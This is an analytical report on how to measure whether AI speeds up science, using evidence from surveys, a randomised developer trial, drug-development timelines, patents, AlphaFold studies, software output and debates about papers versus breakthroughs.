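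A backlog can lengthen the time from question to result. Suppose a laboratory comes up with 10 hypotheses a month and can test 10. With AI it comes up with 15 but can still test only 10. After a year, 60 hypotheses are waiting, and a new one added to the end of the queue waits six months. The laboratory gets no more results than before, and each takes longer to arrive.

The extra ideas are still useful if the laboratory can tell which ones to test first. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't assess the hypotheses' quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so the ideas waiting to be tested may include many that would probably work but wouldn't change much. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, notes that testing remains expensive and slow.

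OpenAI's study shows how far expectations exceed this evidence. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the work required more expertise.

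In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, mostly because research tasks would take less time. Few people dispute that AI makes tasks faster, but the survey can't show whether this shortens whole projects. People who sign up for an AI plan are also probably more optimistic than other scientists. Google's survey has a similar problem because it recruited people through online panels, where frequent AI users may be over-represented. Google sells AI too, but it had little commercial reason to find growing backlogs, so the backlog finding is somewhat more convincing than the reported time savings.

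### How Anthropic got to 16 times

The largest estimates come from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of about 207,000 research sessions from August and September. Its economic model estimates that, with current technology and wide adoption, scientific output would be 2.02 times as high in statistics, 1.96 times in computer science and 1.41 times in chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). If AI did all the non-physical work, output would be 15 to 16 times as high in some fields, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science. Anthropic presents these results as scenarios, not forecasts.

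The limit of 16 comes from an assumption about costs. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace an hour of the researcher's work. That hour of work therefore costs $6 instead of $95, so a fully automated field could pay for about 16 times as much research on a fixed budget.

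The same assumptions imply a much smaller gain in speed. An agent that works through a fully digital project one step at a time finishes 5 times as fast as a person would. Halving the price of AI would double the gain in output from 16 times to about 32 times, but it wouldn't finish any project sooner. The 16-fold figure is best read as an estimate of how many times as many projects the same money could buy.

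The estimates for current technology are much like what Amdahl's law gives when costs replace time. AI could take on between 27% and 52% of the hours in a research project, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. If AI takes on 52% of the hours at about one-sixteenth of the cost, the formula gives 1.95, which is close to the estimates for computer science and statistics.

In the laboratory sciences, about 40% of research time goes on physical work, so Amdahl's law allows at most 2.5 times the output, less than the three to four times in Anthropic's scenario. Reaching that range would require getting more out of each hour in the laboratory, for example by choosing experiments better. With an elasticity of 0.5, METR's formula gives about 3.3 times. Whether laboratories could manage that depends, like the backlog, on how well AI can pick the experiments worth doing.

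The inputs are also uncertain. According to 박정환's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), language models sorted the sessions into research tasks and rated how well AI could do each one. The classifier chose the right task for 69% of 5,000 artificial conversations with known answers. The scenarios also leave out some of the cost of equipment and materials.

The 38% is easy to misread as a share of the whole working week, as 新智元 does when it translates the figure into nearly two days out of five. In the dataset Anthropic used, scientists spend 63.4% of their time outside research tasks, on work such as teaching and reviewing. If the 38% applies only to the remaining time, it is about 14% of the week, or 5.6 hours out of 40. That is close to the seven hours in Google's survey, although the 5.6 hours is a modelled potential saving and Google's figure is what people say they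 already save.

The 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked generating ideas as most important for making discoveries, but it accounted for only 4.2% of sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but made up only about 12% of sessions. Writing takes 16% of research time and made up 32% of Claude sessions, which may help explain why AI affected the number of papers sooner than it affected most other measures.

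### How fast people feel and how fast they are

Surveys of time saved depend on people knowing how long the work would have taken without AI. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

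The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few developers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. The small sample is less likely to explain the gap between the time developers believed they had saved and the measured result. Waiting for an AI system and correcting its code may feel easier than writing the code, and people can mistake less effort for less time.

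These results come from developers who knew their code unusually well and used early 2025 tools, so they don't show that AI slows developers down now. In the follow-up that began in August 2025, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, though both estimates probably understate the benefit because some developers declined to take part. Agents have since become much more capable, including at AI research tasks.

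The trial's more lasting lesson for surveys of scientists is that people can badly misjudge their own speed. The developers' estimate was off by 39 percentage points. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week is a saving of 17.5%, so an error half as large as the developers' could account for all of it. Scientists may judge their time better, and they have better tools than the developers had, so the saving is probably above zero. But a survey alone can't establish that it is seven hours. A trial that randomly gave some research groups access to AI and timed whole projects would be much more informative, though groups may now be as unwilling to give up AI as METR's developers were.

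### One drug, from target to Phase 3

Drug development has well-dated stages, which makes it easier to see where time goes. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes that work.

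| Stage | Dates | Length | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | 2019 to February 2021 | About 18 months | Yes |
| Safety tests before the main human trials | February 2021 to February 2022 | 12 months | No clear sign |
| Phase 1, testing safety in healthy people | February 2022 to June 2023 | 16 months | No clear sign |
| Phase 2a, a small trial in patients | June 2023 to November 2024 | 17 months | No clear sign |
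| Preparing for Phase 3 | November 2024 to September 2026 | 22 months | No clear sign |
| Phase 3 and approval | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030, if all goes well | 3 to 4 years | Unknown |

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that Phase 3 had begun on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if the trial succeeds. The project would then have taken about 10 or 11 years from start to approval, with the stage that AI shortened making up about 14% of that time.

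Insilico says reaching a candidate molecule usually takes two and a half to four years. By that comparison, AI saved one to two and a half years, which would make the whole path roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as without AI. Even if AI had chosen the target and designed the molecule overnight, the remaining stages would take about nine years.

AI might also cut some of those nine years. In Phase 2a, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks, but 17 months passed between the first dose and the announcement of results. Much of the remaining time goes on finding patients, following them up and analysing data. Software could plausibly help with all of these, though it can't make a scarred lung respond sooner. A longer Phase 3 trial is also necessary because the early evidence is thin. At the highest daily dose, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres, compared with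 a fall of 20 millilitres in the placebo group, but each group had fewer than 20 patients.

AI could also speed up drug development by picking molecules that fail less often. Suppose 10% of the drugs that enter human trials reach approval. If AI raised this to 20%, companies would get twice as many approved drugs from the same number of trials, even if each took as long as before. Rentosertib can't show whether this is happening, since it is only one drug and is followed closely because it has not failed so far. Estimating a success rate would require following every AI-designed drug that entered trials in a given year, including those that companies quietly dropped.

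## Patents, products and other practical use

An approved drug shows that a discovery has become useful outside the laboratory, but approvals are too rare and come too late to track the pace of research from year to year. Patents, citations in clinical work and finished products give earlier signs, but each also depends on things other than research, such as legal strategy or customer demand.

### What a patent count records

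A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years from filing. The applicant has to persuade an examiner that the invention is new, useful and not obvious. A patent count is therefore a count of partly checked outputs. The examiner compares the application with earlier documents but doesn't build the invention or find out whether anyone wants it.

Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so in December 2026 the public record is nearly complete only for applications filed by June 2025, before most of the AI results of 2026.

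Patent counts also vary for reasons unrelated to how much people invent. Some firms patent almost everything, while others keep their methods secret. A firm may split one invention into several applications so that rivals find it harder to work around, and some patent offices are stricter than others. AI could add to these differences by making applications cheaper to write. Suppose a firm makes 100 inventions a year and patents 30. If cheaper drafting makes it worth patenting 45, its patent count rises by half even though it still makes 100 inventions a year.

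### Picking out the important patents

Most patents matter little, so economists often weight each one by how many later patents cite it, but citations can be a very poor measure of importance. In 2002 the US patent office granted a five-year-old a patent for a method of swinging on a swing. By 2018 it had 11 citations, some from patents on proteins that bind to DNA, while Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent had 10. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, attribute this to gaps in the early records and the discretion of examiners, who added many of the swing patent's citations.

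Their alternative uses only the text of patents:

importance = total similarity to patents from the next five years ÷ total similarity to patents from the previous five years

The similarity of two patents runs from 0, when they share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. Rare words count for more, and Kelly and colleagues judge rarity by the patents that existed before the older of the two. Otherwise Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent would get little credit for the phrase "alternating current", because so many later patents used it. A patent's score is its total similarity to later patents divided by its total similarity to earlier ones. A patent with totals of 60 for later patents and 20 for earlier ones scores 3. If both totals are 60, it scores 1, because its technology was already common.

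Kelly and colleagues tested the score on about 250 historically important patents, which on average ranked above 74% of all patents, compared with 50% for a random selection. The score is therefore informative, but it is unreliable for single inventions. For example, it put pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. Newer methods may do better. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) reports that modern language models match people's judgements of patent similarity much more closely than word-counting methods do.

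Weighting patents adds years of delay. Scoring a patent filed in 2026 requires data on every patent filed through 2031, and patent offices will not publish the last of those applications until mid-2033.

A surge in filings would also distort the score, because the score adds up similarities instead of averaging them. If AI drafting led to 50% more patents in the next five years than in the previous five, the typical score would rise by about half. Comparing each patent only with others from the same year would remove this effect, but also hide a real rise in the quality of that year's inventions.

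### Three measures from one source

A study that reports several measures at once can look more reliable than it is. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an AI tool that a large, unnamed American company had supposedly given to 1,018 materials scientists in three waves, with teams randomly assigned to each wave. The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes, and that the materials, patents and products were all more original than before.

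The paper seemed to have what other studies lacked: random assignment, a real company and data on each stage from discovery to product. Even the shrinking gains it reported at later stages were what economists would expect. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that a witness cited it in testimony to Congress in November 2024, and that *Nature* featured it weeks later. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service also cited it.

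In January 2025, the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who had championed the work. Elkan doubted that a company with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it. The economists took their concerns to MIT, which announced on 16 May in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked arXiv to withdraw the paper, and Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on its findings.

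MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing privacy rules. Dugan and Lahart report that Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real but that he had faked an agreement to use them after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M, the only American materials companies Elkan could think of with that many scientists, both denied running the experiment. Two drafts of the paper also differed on basic facts, such as the number of research teams, which was 421 in the April 2024 draft and 221 in the September draft.

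The 44%, 39% and 17% figures are therefore not evidence about AI, and their agreement adds nothing. If three measures come from separate sources, fail independently and each have a 20% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If they all come from one dataset that has a 20% chance of being worthless, that chance is 20%, and adding more measures from the same dataset wouldn't lower it.

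Too much agreement between measures can be a warning sign. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nearly every measure in the paper gave a clear and statistically significant result, which is unusual for real data. The paper's patent claim should have been the easiest to check, because patent offices publish applications and usually name the owner. But the company was not named, so nobody could look up its filings.

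### Measures of downstream use

Use by other people is a stronger test than a patent, and researchers measure it in several ways.

| Measure | What it records | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in a patent | An inventor or examiner linked the result to an invention | Examiners' habits, fashionable topics |
| Citation in a clinical article | Researchers who study patients referred to the result | Many citations are only background |
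| Independent replication | Another group repeated the work and got the same answer | Few groups try, and failures often go unpublished |
| Drug approval | A regulator accepted the evidence from trials | Long trials, changes in the rules |
| Adoption by practitioners | People use the result in their ordinary work | Price, habit, marketing |

Strictly speaking, replication tests whether a discovery is valid, but people often replicate a result because they want to build on it. Citations are the easiest sign of use to collect and the weakest, since people can cite work without using it.

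Counting indirect citations can make use look much larger than it is. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that more than 35,000 papers had cited its protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and that more than 200,000 had incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. The larger number must include many papers that never cite AlphaFold but cite a paper that does, or a paper further along the chain.

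### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold 2 is probably the best test case for downstream use because it arrived suddenly and researchers have had several years to apply it. Finding the structure of one protein by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released the program and 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it had released more than 200 million.

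Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, made the most careful evaluation of what followed. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures scientists had already found by experiment, which were only about 8% of the proteins they considered. They could therefore use these "solved" proteins as a comparison group for the "unsolved" ones. Their sample covered 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, and they left out papers that mainly reported a structure. In simplified form, they estimated:

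relative change = (papers on unsolved proteins after ÷ before) ÷ (papers on solved proteins after ÷ before) − 1

Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers because solved proteins had been getting 9 to 18 times as many papers each as unsolved ones. Before AlphaFold, research on the two groups had grown at similar rates. Afterwards, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to solved ones, depending on how they counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the gap had reached 35% to 40%. The estimate fell to between 7% and 17% when they also counted a protein as solved if scientists had the structure of a moderately similar one.

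This is good evidence that research changed direction, but it doesn't show that research increased. Suppose biologists publish 50 papers a year on solved proteins and 50 on unsolved ones, then switch five papers from solved to unsolved. Unsolved proteins now get 55 papers and solved ones 45, a relative rise of 22%, but the total is still 100.

AlphaFold may also not explain the whole shift. If it had caused a 35% rise in papers on unsolved proteins, about a quarter of those papers in 2024 would not have been written without it. But only about 2% of all protein papers that year cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. The rate was about 50% higher for unsolved proteins, which is consistent with AlphaFold having an effect. Many scientists probably use the predictions without citing them, but this would have to be very common to account for the gap.

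Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar shift in a different collection of papers. Among papers that relied on protein structures, the share dealing with genes that had no experimental structure had been falling for years. It began rising after 2021, and by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above the old trend. Both studies use the same public archive to identify which structures scientists had solved, so they aren't fully independent, but they still support each other much better than three numbers from one anonymous company do.

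Structural biologists, whose work AlphaFold might have replaced, adopted it without depositing noticeably more or fewer structures, so a count of structures would not show the change in how they work. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, the analysis is easier if it starts from a structure similar to the target. Before AlphaFold, scientists who had no known similar structure were about 40 percentage points less likely to use this shortcut than those who had one. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points, and when scientists used the shortcut for proteins with no known similar structure, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

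*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), an Innovation Growth Lab evaluation, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher. This can be true even though the total number of structures deposited hardly changed. Sun and colleagues linked about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold 2, and if a fifth of the work had grown by 45%, the total would have risen by only 9%. But as with papers per scientist, the higher rate may reflect the most productive researchers adopting the tool sooner.

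The evidence on medical and commercial use is weaker. Hill and Stein looked at published tests of whether potential drugs attach to a protein, an early step in drug development, and found no detectable shift towards unsolved proteins. There may still have been one, since their estimate is imprecise, only 1% of the proteins had any such tests, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists first have to learn what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease, because a structure alone gives a company little reason to start looking for a drug.

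Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared work that built on AlphaFold with ordinary structural biology and with work that built on other leading methods. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as ordinary papers to be cited in clinical articles, but researchers who had adopted AlphaFold were no more likely to be cited in them. Patents were 23% to 34% more likely to cite AlphaFold-linked work, and the increase was similar for work that built on other leading methods.

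Scientists may use AlphaFold in the projects that were already closest to medicine, which would make the papers look more useful even if each scientist's work as a whole had not changed. Google DeepMind quoted the doubling for papers when it announced the results, but Innovation Growth Lab, which ran the evaluation, called the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed" in *AI and science are colliding*. DeepMind supported the evaluation, although the Lab kept full control of the methods, according to the project's web page.

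### From lines of code to finished software

Software moves from activity to use much faster than medicine does, and developers leave a public record of most of the stages. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how their activity changed.

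The study covered autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools combined |
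|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The last column adds together separate estimates from different groups of developers, so it doesn't show that the same people wrote 17.3 times as much code. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which could not publish a release themselves.

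Like scientists who take up LLMs, developers may adopt a tool just as a busy period begins. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker raised them by 23%, so busy periods can't easily explain a rise of 109%. The effect on releases is less certain, because it built up gradually instead of jumping at adoption, and it was 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for the other two interactive agents.

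The drop from 17.3 to 1.3 probably exaggerates how much of the benefit disappears. AI agents tend to write wordier code, which inflates the number of lines, and each release may now contain more new features, which wouldn't raise the number of releases. But wordiness can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the loss to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next, which means the human work limits the gain from extra output. The estimate is rough because it comes from fitting a simple model to the autocomplete results alone.

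Brand notes that even a release is often not the end of production, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But total use of each month's new apps over their first three months was flat or falling in all three stores.

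New iPhone apps also became more likely to find almost no users, with the share that had fewer than ten ratings after three months rising from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that better matches between apps and users can't explain the flat totals. If the number of new apps doubles while the share reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings still rises by a third. Some of those apps could suit their users better than the older apps they replaced.

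The flat totals may also reflect limited demand. People have limited time for apps, and they have to find a good new one in search results before they can try it. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish limited demand from poor quality. Their data also stop in early 2026. The effect of Claude Code on commits had risen sharply when a better model came out in late 2025, so the effect on releases may have grown since the data ended.

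### Delay, markets and regulation

Measures of use are hard to inflate because someone other than the inventor has to spend time or money, or take a risk. An AI agent can produce a hundred apps in the time it once took to write one, but it can't easily create demand for them. Similarly, the number of software flaws exploited lagged behind the number catalogued.

This measure is reliable but slow. Scientists published the structure of a protein that HIV needs to reproduce in 1989, and the first drug to block it reached patients in 1995. Hill and Stein describe those six years as unusually fast, since 10 to 15 is typical. AlphaFold's predictions were released in July 2021, so even six years would run to July 2027. A lack of approved drugs for newly predicted proteins in 2026 would therefore be no reason to think that AlphaFold had failed.

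The HIV drug also shows how regulation affects the measure. It arrived quickly partly because regulators had introduced faster reviews in response to the AIDS epidemic. Approval times would have fallen even if the chemistry had taken as long as ever. Conversely, a shortage of trial patients or reviewers could keep the number of approvals flat even if laboratories found twice as many good candidates.

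Comparing results at the same age removes part of the problem. Demirer and colleagues gave every app three months, so older apps had no head start. For biology, researchers could count how many discoveries made in 2026 were used by other groups by the end of 2028, and compare that with how many made in 2018 were used by the end of 2020. This would give an answer years before any drug approval, although it would favour discoveries that people can use quickly, such as software and datasets, over those that take a decade to become useful.

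## Why output can rise while breakthroughs do not

The number of new iPhone apps roughly doubled while total use of new apps stayed flat. People who study science have long suspected that something similar happens with papers.

### The production-progress paradox

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that papers have multiplied for a century without a matching rise in progress, and that AI will probably widen the gap. By progress they mean breakthroughs in understanding, such as plate tectonics. Before it, geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and more papers of that kind would not have achieved the same progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, doubling every 12 or 13 years, while progress, by the measures they collect, stayed constant or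 slowed. They call this the "production-progress paradox".

Some of their evidence is the fall in disruption scores and research productivity. They also cite three other findings:

- The number of distinct phrases in the titles of papers grew until the early 2000s, then stopped growing.
- Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although science had far more money and people by then.
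- In 1970, 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries were less than 20 years old. By 2015 only half were.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Papers that are easier to produce compete for the same readers, and universities still reward people for publishing more. AI also introduces errors. Narayanan and Kapoor had already found reports of machine learning mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.

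They also worry about understanding, because AI could make good predictions from bad theories. Ancient astronomers did this when they kept a wrong model of the planets accurate by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the orbits. Solving problems too quickly can also drive researchers out of a field. The mathematician William Thurston proved the main theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, in papers that few people could follow. Other mathematicians then left the subject, although he thought many good questions remained.

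Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider a slowdown inevitable. AI could help find errors in papers and code, and universities could change what they reward.

### Delayed, diluted or already rising

The Nobel figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the number of prizes is nearly fixed. Suppose a field gets one prize a year and goes from making one prize-worthy discovery a year to making two. If the committee honours them in order, after 40 years it will be honouring discoveries that are 20 years old. The share of recent discoveries among the winners would fall because the field had sped up. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slower recognition could explain the trend.

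Breakthroughs may also have become a smaller share of all papers without becoming rarer, since the essay notes that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the decline in breakthroughs relative to people and money is much clearer than any decline in their total number. The record before AI is therefore closer to a steady number of breakthroughs that took more and more people and money than to a slowdown.

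The number of breakthroughs is now rising in some fields. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay discussed the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it disputed were predicting what much better systems would do. This objection has held up well in mathematics, where AI helped solve many famous problems in 2026. The concern about understanding still applies there, and one sign of trouble would be students avoiding the areas where AI has solved the best-known problems.

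The paradox remains a problem for fields where answers are hard to check. Part of the reason is that slow experiments limit the pace of discovery, however fast people write. The other main explanations are that scientists put less work into each paper, readers miss good papers, researchers crowd into the same topics, and the remaining problems are harder.

### Less work on each paper

A scientist who saves time with AI can use it to improve the current paper or to start another. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses biologists' models of how animals look for food to work out which choice is better. A bird picking berries from a bush finds them more and more slowly. It should leave when the bush yields fewer berries a minute than the bird averages overall, including time spent flying between bushes.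 If the bushes are closer together, it should leave each one sooner.

A research project in the model has up to three stages:

1. Discovery takes a fixed time, after which the researcher knows the project's value and can drop it or develop it.
2. Required work, such as making figures and submitting the paper, takes another fixed time.
3. Improvement, such as running follow-up experiments or ruling out other explanations, can take as long as the researcher likes, but each month adds less than the one before.

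The researcher tries to maximise this quantity:

long-run payoff = average benefit per project ÷ average time per project

A researcher does best to stop improving a paper once another month would add less than the long-run payoff per month. When AI shortens discovery or required work, that payoff rises, so the researcher should stop sooner.

For example, suppose every project has the same potential value, and b months of improvement achieve b ÷ (b + 1) of it, so one month achieves half and three months three-quarters. The table shows the best policy before AI, after AI shortens the fixed stages, and after AI instead makes improvement four times as fast.

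| | Before AI | Shorter fixed stages | Faster improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and required work | 9 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| Improvement | 3 months | 2 months | 1.5 months |
| Papers a year | 1 | 2 | 1.14 |
| Share of potential achieved per paper | 75% | 67% | 86% |
| Total value a year | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.98 |

AI makes papers less thorough when it speeds up the fixed stages and more thorough when it speeds up improvement. When projects differ in value, AI also affects which ones researchers publish. They become pickier when AI speeds up discovery, because finding a new project takes less time, and less picky when it speeds up required work, because a weak project takes less time to write up.

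Duede and colleagues conclude that AI pushes scientists "to do more, less well". In 李's *科学家使用大型语言模型将“做得更多，质量更差”* (2026), a Chinese news report, the economist Joshua Gans replies that researchers can still choose to refine their work, and that more output may justify less polishing. The total value per year rises in every case in the table, which supports his reply.

The model therefore needs a further assumption to explain a shortage of breakthroughs. One candidate is that a paper changes its field only if the author achieves at least 70% of the paper's potential. The researcher in the table would then go from one such paper a year to none, despite publishing twice as many papers overall. The assumption seems plausible for a theory that needs careful defence against objections. It is less plausible for a promising drug target, since other laboratories can do the follow-up experiments.

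The other assumptions are mostly generous to AI. It makes no mistakes and costs almost nothing, and researchers lack only time. Universities and journals don't change what they reward. Researchers can always find new projects as good as the old ones, and no project loses value because others publish more. That last assumption is doubtful when everyone speeds up at once. If good projects run short, total value will rise less than the table shows.

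Gans's own experience fits the prediction about weak projects. In *Reflections on Vibe Researching* (2026), he looked back on a year of using AI to write economics papers as fast as possible. He finished more of his weaker ideas because he kept going past the points where he would normally have dropped them. He did not realise how minor some results were until outside referees told him, as quoted in *more on vibe researching* (2026). The AI also made subtle errors in his economic models, contrary to the assumption that it makes none.

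Broader evidence is limited. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues put most of the time they saved back into research, but that could mean new projects or better versions of old ones. Reading and writing made up more than half of the messages studied by Liao and colleagues. Those tasks belong mostly to discovery and required work, where the model predicts less thorough papers. But AI agents can now run many additional checks with little effort, which should make papers more thorough. Brand found no fall in the number of theorems per paper up to 2025.

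Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who helped build the model, told 李 that language models mostly expose an existing problem with incentives. He would judge candidates for permanent jobs by their five best papers, so a sixth would help them only if it was better than one of those five.

### Too many papers for the readers

A thorough paper can still have no effect if too few people read it. If a field has 1,000 researchers who each read 50 new papers a year, a paper gets 50 readers on average when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, but only 5 when it publishes 10,000. If an unfamiliar idea needs 20 readers before someone builds on it, nearly every paper would reach 20 in the first case. In the second, almost none would by chance, so having a famous author would help a great deal.

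Johan Chu and James Evans argued in 2021 that in large fields, output can rise while breakthroughs do not. Readers who can't keep up rely on papers they already know to be important, so "a deluge of new publications entrenches top-cited papers" (quoted by Narayanan and Kapoor). Authors then have less reason to take risks, because unusual work is more likely to go unnoticed. Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers and found that new papers attracted relatively fewer citations as the amount of research in a field grew, according to an immunologist's essay, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*.

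This pattern could appear even if readers find every good paper. If most of the additional papers are minor, new papers will get fewer citations on average. Large fields may also differ from small ones in other ways, such as age. AI could make good papers harder to find by adding more papers, or easier to find by helping people search. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who used language models cited a more varied set of earlier work, which is the opposite of what Chu and Evans would predict for readers who can't keep up.

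Peer review should help readers choose, but it also takes time. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* points out that the journal system works best when papers take a lot of work to produce, because they take a lot of work to evaluate. A July article in *Science*, *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), describes human checking of AI-generated papers as a growing bottleneck. Evans told 李 that submissions to the two journals he edits had risen about ninefold, and that more than 90% were AI-generated junk. If 100 submissions become 900 and 90% are junk, 90 serious papers remain, slightly fewer than the original 100. This is one editor's impression, but it shows how output could rise sharply without any increase in useful work.

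Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) found signs of strain in 73,089 reviews from computer science conferences in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025. They suggest that reviewers increasingly receive papers outside their expertise. But the machine-learning conference ICLR appears to be the only one in their sample with reviews from before 2021, so part of the fall could come from adding conferences with different reviewers.

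Several conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted about 20 papers a round while the others submitted about two. Without the rule, and ignoring topics, the five would do 5% of the reviewing, compared with about a third under its strongest version. Because the simulated reviewers prefer work like their own, the accepted papers then cluster around the tastes of those five. The result depends heavily on the settings, which give a reviewer's taste 7.5 times the weight of quality, and Lu and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a prediction.

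### Crowding into the same topics

More researchers make more discoveries only if they don't all pursue the same ideas. Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough in AI has drawn people towards the winning approach and used up the variety of ideas needed for the next one. They compare this to Tasmania, where people lost skills such as fishing after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. In formal models, such losses happen because people have too few others to learn from. A large field could lose ideas in a similar way if everyone in it learns the same things.

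The study covers 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. To measure concentration, Lu and colleagues took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It rose to 0.33 by 2025.

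Researchers also moved into AI. They changed their main subfield 918,862 times, and 53.81% of these moves ended in AI. At most 46.19% were moves out of AI, so moves in outnumbered moves out by at least 70,000. But the categories are rough. "AI" includes topics such as QR codes, and one paper can change the main subfield of someone who publishes little.

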